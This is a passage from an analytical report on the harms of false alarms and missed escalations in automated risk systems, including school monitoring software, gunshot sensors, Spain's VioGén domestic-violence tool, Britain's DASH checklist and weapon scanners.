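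Most of those false alarms probably took a few minutes of a staff member's time and intruded somewhat on a student's privacy, but some did more harm. The principal's office called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as possible nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so students could prove the mistake only if they had kept copies. Another student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

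The worst case in the investigation began in August 2023, when friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a line about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers questioned and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

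Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". He has a point, because the software only found the words, and people decided to arrest a child over them. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to ask what a student meant. But a company that sells alerts to schools there can foresee that some jokes will end in arrests, and could choose more carefully which messages it forwards.

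In Polk County, Florida, almost 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been about to kill themselves, but others may have spent a frightening few days in hospital unnecessarily. Forced admission can also harm people even when the risk is real.

Schools say that the alerts also save lives. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". Preventing even two or three deaths would justify hundreds of dismissed alerts about homework. But neither the district's figure nor Gaggle's own count of lives saved includes a comparison with similar schools that don't use monitoring. Saving lives also doesn't justify the Tennessee arrest, because a school can look for suicidal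 students without calling the police about a joke.

### Distrust and guarded speech

Diffuse harm is plausible in both settings, but the evidence for it is weak. After St. Louis installed gunshot sensors, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30%, according to a 2020 study that the Chicago inspector general cites. Residents may have lost faith in the police, or they may have assumed that the sensors had already reported the shots. The second explanation is less troubling, but police would still lose descriptions that only a caller could give.

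Students at schools that use monitoring software may learn which words trigger alerts and stop using them. A student who hears that "mental health" triggered an alert may decide not to tell a friend about feeling suicidal, at least not on a school account. A false alarm about one student would then lead to a missed escalation for another. A school could test for this effect by surveying students before it turns the software on and again a year later, ideally with the same surveys at a similar school that doesn't use it.

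### Who bears the harm

Chicago put its sensors on the South and West Sides, in mostly Black and Latino areas with high rates of gun violence, and two districts there accounted for almost a quarter of the alerts. New York's auditors found that sensors broadly covered the places with the most shootings, although the police at first left out five precincts with high numbers. This is strong evidence that residents of these areas are more exposed to false alarms. They would be more exposed even if the software were equally accurate everywhere, because false alerts can only occur where there are sensors.

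The people the sensors were supposed to protect stand to gain most if the system works, since they are more likely to be shot. But the people who waited longer for help were mostly from this same group. Chicago dispatchers seldom send officers outside their own district, and Topper and Ferrazares found no clear sign of delays in neighbouring districts.

It is much less clear whether a false alert is more likely to end in a search or an injury when the person nearby is Black. The inspector general's figures on stops don't compare racial groups. To answer the question, researchers would need to know who was present at each alert, including the people officers chose not to stop.

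Even the claim that school software monitors poorer students more is mostly an inference. Students without their own computer probably do more of their private writing on school devices, where the software scans it. The figures from Lawrence and Polk County don't show whether poorer students received more false alarms.

### What happens after a false alarm

Most of these gaps exist because agencies stop recording once they decide nothing happened. Chicago recorded no outcome for one alert in six, and its most common outcome code could mean anything from a quick drive past to a long search. Officers were supposed to write the alert's ten-digit number on their stop reports, but about 80% of the reports the inspector general could match had only the last five digits. New York police don't track the time they spend on unconfirmed alerts. Schools generally know their rate of false alerts only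 if they measure it themselves, because the companies don't publish it.

A police force could supply much of the missing evidence by keeping a short record of every alert, including those that officers dismiss. Officers would record whom they stopped, whether they drew a weapon or used handcuffs, how long they stayed and whether anyone was hurt. A school could record whether staff questioned or disciplined the student, or called the police. Someone would also have to contact the person a few weeks later, because a record that ends when the officers leave can't show whether a student is afraid to go back to school.

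## Evidence of harm from missed escalations

The harm from a missed escalation is often obvious, but nobody can observe how much of it an alert would have prevented, because that depends on whether anyone would have acted on the alert and whether the action would have worked. Suppose a risk tool rated 100 women low-risk before their partners killed them. If police would have acted on a higher rating in 80 of those cases, and protection would have prevented 30% of those 80 killings, correct ratings would have saved 24 of the 100 women.

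The failure can also occur at different points. The machine can fail to flag the danger, as cameras did at a Nashville high school in 2025. A person can see the flag and judge it too weak to escalate, as OpenAI's reviewers did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The response to a correct warning can also fail, as when a court orders a man to stay away from his former partner and he kills her anyway. This isn't a missed escalation, because somebody recognised the danger, but public criticism of a risk tool often includes such cases. Making the software more sensitive directly addresses only the first kind of failure.

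### How VioGén turns answers into protection

The best evidence comes from domestic abuse cases, because police assess the same couples repeatedly and often learn of later attacks. The VioGén system has operated since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

An officer fills in a 35-item form after interviewing the woman and, where possible, the suspect, witnesses and relatives. The items include whether aggression or threats have escalated in the past six months and whether she has told the suspect she wants to leave. The software gives some answers more weight than others and combines them into a risk level. The officer has up to 72 hours to revise the form as more information comes in.

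Under the current rules, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the software does not learn from new cases and its cut-offs stay fixed. Each level adds compulsory protection measures to those of the levels below. The case numbers in the table are for 31 October 2026 and come from Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026).

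| Level | Active cases | Reassessment within | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 (83.7%) | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Calls or visits, emergency numbers, safety advice |
| Medium | 16,405 (15.3%) | 30 days | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 1,026 (1.0%) | 7 days | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag |
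| Extreme | 20 (0.02%) | 72 hours | Permanent police guard |

Officers can raise the level but not lower it, so they can correct the software's misses but not its false alarms.

Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that the level, in the version used until 2024, estimated the risk of any new abuse, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders, rather than mainly the risk of murder. In 2019, the ministry added a separate calculation for very serious or lethal violence. In August 2026, the resulting alert covered 14,046 active cases, including almost four in five medium-risk cases, according to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026).

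### Women killed after a low rating

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) examined judicial reports on 98 women whose current or former partners killed them after VioGén had assessed their risk. The system had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk, its two lowest levels at the time.

Those 98 are fewer than half of the 247 assessed women killed since 2007, and the interior ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a partner other than the one assessed committed others. These objections are fair, since a rating covers only the man who was assessed. But the ministry could resolve them by publishing each woman's last rating before her death, its date and whether it concerned the man who killed her.

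One of the women was Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her low-risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death.

Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home, and neighbours told the newspaper that police never questioned them, so the software's score may have been based on incomplete answers. A judge granted a restraining order within days, but friends and family say her husband largely ignored it, moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the risk score was low. By then, the threats and the breached order were much better evidence of the danger she faced than the score was.

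In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day she appeared in court with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. The system's error contributed to the judge's, because the judge treated the score as a reason to discount a visible injury. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

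People can also use a rating to answer a question it was not designed for. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to bar her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the case low-risk, but that rating concerned the danger to the mother. The father killed both girls in September 2018. Police began assessing the danger to children separately in 2019.

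Officers accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time. That estimate also appears in an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, though the audit had only limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). The high rate may mean that officers defer too readily, but they would also accept most ratings from a very good tool. A better test would compare how often women were attacked after officers raised their ratings with how often women with the same original ratings were attacked after officers left those ratings unchanged. The added protection that comes with a higher rating would hide part of the difference.

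### Why some deaths in the low-risk group are expected

About 83% of active cases in 2024 were rated negligible or low risk, but those cases accounted for only 56% of the 98 killings in the judicial reports. This suggests that the ratings were at least somewhat informative about who would be killed.

If a rating of medium or above counts as an alert, VioGén's sensitivity for killings was 44% and its false positive rate was about 17%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6, near the bottom of the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen gives for US pretrial tools. The ministry says that about 0.03% of assessed women were killed. Together, these figures give a rate of roughly 1 killing per 4,900 women rated below medium and 1 per 1,300 women rated medium or above. These estimates are crude because the reports and the case counts cover different years. They may also understate how well the ratings worked,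 since police gave more protection to women with higher ratings and may have saved some of them.

A much better tool would still miss many killings. For example, if a tool rated 84,000 women low-risk and 16,000 higher-risk, and the risk of death was 1 in 10,000 in the low-risk group and 1 in 1,000 in the higher-risk group, about 8 low-risk women and 16 higher-risk women would die. A third of the deaths would follow a low rating, despite the tenfold difference in risk. Suicide prediction has the same problem because many suicides occur among people whom clinicians rated low-risk.

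The 55 deaths show that "low risk" is a poor reason to refuse someone help, particularly since most later attacks aren't fatal, but they don't by themselves prove that VioGén is a bad tool. In the ministry's own figures, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. If those rates still held, about 7,000 to 12,500 of the women now rated at low risk would report being harmed again.

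Changing the threshold would not have helped most of the women killed by partners or former partners in Spain, because the police had never assessed them. Of the 990 women killed between 2007 and 2024, 743 were not in VioGén. In 2026, 34 of the 47 women killed by 23 November had made no earlier complaint.

### What changed in 2025

The VioGén-2 platform began operating in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level, officially because some women given that label later suffered serious assaults. Police must also enter more information about each victim, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

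The new label, "low", is less misleading than "negligible", which a judge could more easily read as "safe". But the share of women rated low-risk has barely changed. It was 83% in 2024, when there were two low levels, and 85% in October 2025, according to the counts in Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). A year later it was 83.7%. The ministry's bulletin gives the number of women at each level but not how many were attacked again, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether the new version misses fewer escalations.

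On 1 December 2026, the acting interior minister announced another revision of the VioGén assessment, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026)). According to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026), the ministry prepared it after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and the next government will have to introduce it.

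The ministry can't tell from killings alone which indicators are useful. If 80% of the killers had harassed their victims online, and 70% of the other men in VioGén had done the same, online harassment would be a weak warning sign, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. To make this comparison, the ministry needs its records on the hundreds of thousands of women who survived.

### Britain's DASH checklist

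British police have mostly used DASH, a checklist of 27 questions about domestic abuse, stalking and "honour"-based violence. An officer asks the questions and then grades the case standard, medium or high, whereas VioGén calculates the rating. A high grade usually leads to a specialist adviser for the victim and a meeting of local agencies.

In *Dashing Hopes?* (2019), Emily Turner, Juanjo Medina and Gavin Brown compared a large police force's grades with what happened afterwards. The grades were at best weak predictors of who would be victimised again, and most of the individual questions were weak predictors too. This suggests a problem with the questions or the answers, as well as with officers' judgement.

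Jeffrey Grogger, Ria Ivandic and colleagues (2021) then tested machine learning on data from Greater Manchester. They first compared DASH with a rule that predicts no further violence for anyone. DASH was less accurate than this rule, and the people it cleared were about as likely to suffer further violence as victims overall. The second result is weaker evidence against DASH than it seems. Suppose 12% of all victims suffer further violence, and a tool grades a tenth of them high-risk, of whom 24% do. The tool has found a group at twice the average risk, but the rate among the rest is still 10.7%.

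Machine learning applied to the same questionnaire did better than the officers' grades, assuming that a miss is worse than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a victim is 50%, and so few victims have a risk that high that the best choice is to flag almost nobody. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9.1%, which is below the average risk in the example above, and a model may flag a large share of all victims. A police force that adopted such a model would need either many more staff or a milder response.

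Models that used two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the DASH answers improved them very little. Grogger and colleagues suggest using criminal histories to prioritise calls, then a more discriminating questionnaire to remove the false alarms. The first step could happen before an officer arrives, and wouldn't depend on what a frightened person is willing to say. But that step would work badly for someone like Hemid, who had never reported her husband before.

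The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, developed another questionnaire, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), to replace DASH for front-line officers. DARA concentrates on controlling and coercive behaviour and asks how often it happens. Forces have adopted it at different times. In October 2025, the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, said that DASH did not work, but that she needed a replacement before she could drop it. DARA's pilot found that officers became better at recognising coercive control. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it doesn't show whether DARA's grades predict later violence better than DASH's.

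### Weapons that the machines missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was monitoring the school's cameras but did not flag his gun.

School officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to recognise his gun, and Omnilert said the gun wasn't visible to them. The system did raise an alert later, when it detected the guns of arriving police officers. If Omnilert is right, a lower threshold would have made no difference, because the cameras captured no image of the gun for the software to score. The remedy would be more cameras or better-placed ones, which a school should consider before it pays for the software.

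Even an alert might not have saved Josselin. The shooting lasted seconds, whereas the official review of the Kenwood alert took about two minutes. To help, the software would have had to detect the gun in a corridor well before the shooter used it, and it can't detect a pistol that a student keeps in a bag or under his clothes.

After the shooting, Nashville's schools turned to Evolv's walk-through scanners, which can find hidden weapons. Two months before the shooting, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The FTC cited a seven-inch knife that passed through a school's scanner in October 2022 and was used to stab a student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and let some schools cancel their contracts.

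According to the commission's complaint, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the students walking in set off the scanner, staff would have to search 500 bags for every 1,000 arrivals. Evolv's marketing had implied that there was hardly any trade-off between detecting weapons and avoiding false alarms, and the school learned otherwise only after a student was hurt.

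### Does catching more cases reduce harm?

Spain's interior ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since VioGén began. Police protection may explain some of that fall, but the share of women attacked again would fall even without it if women now report abuse earlier or report milder abuse. The published evaluations of VioGén have been fairly positive, but critics point out that the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

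The evidence is better for one response, arrest. Sofia Amaral, Gordon Dahl and colleagues (2023) studied more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands of England. Some officers arrest suspects more readily than others, and chance largely determines which officers attend. The researchers estimate that an arrest cut further calls over the next year by 51%. They also looked at calls from third parties and concluded that calls fell because there was less violence, not because victims had become afraid to phone.

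An older experiment gives reason to doubt that arrest always helps. In Milwaukee in the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned suspects in less serious cases to arrest or a warning. When Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris traced the victims 23 years later, those whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died, mostly of common illnesses. Nobody knows why, and the increase was concentrated among Black women. The two studies come from different countries and decades, so a police force can't simply average their results.

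Neither tested a response to a risk score. A study in Oklahoma by Jill Messing and colleagues (2015) came closer. Officers asked victims a short set of questions about danger, and phoned a counsellor from the scene when the answers suggested a high risk of death. Women at high risk who received this help later reported less frequent and less severe violence than similar women interviewed before the programme began. The women were not assigned at random, and many dropped out before the follow-up, so the study is only weak evidence that the programme reduced violence.

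No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether a higher VioGén or DASH rating prevents violence, or whether gun-detection cameras prevent shootings. Spain could get a good answer about VioGén without a trial, by comparing women who score just below the cut-off for medium risk with women who score just above it. Because the cut-off is fixed, the two groups should be very similar, except that the second gets patrols. If fewer women in the second group are attacked, the patrols probably help. Researchers would have to allow for officers who raise a rating or adjust an answer to push a woman over the cut-off. They would also need the scores, and the government has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

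Until someone makes that comparison, the case for rating more women at medium or above depends on whether police could protect them. Moving everyone rated low risk to medium would raise that group's reassessments from 360,000–540,000 a year to almost 1.1 million. A police commander in Seville told The New York Times that his teams already receive about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that units that assess victims are overloaded or don't yet exist.

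Round-the-clock guarding is the strongest protection and the hardest to extend to more women. It takes about five full-time officers per woman, so the 20 women at extreme risk need about 100. Guarding everyone at high risk as well would take more than 5,000. Yet a restraining order is not enough for some women. Eight of those killed in 2026 had one in force when they died, according to Elia. A higher risk score could have helped them only if it had led to protection the order did not provide, such as an electronic tag that alerted police when the man came near and officers close enough to reach the woman before he did.
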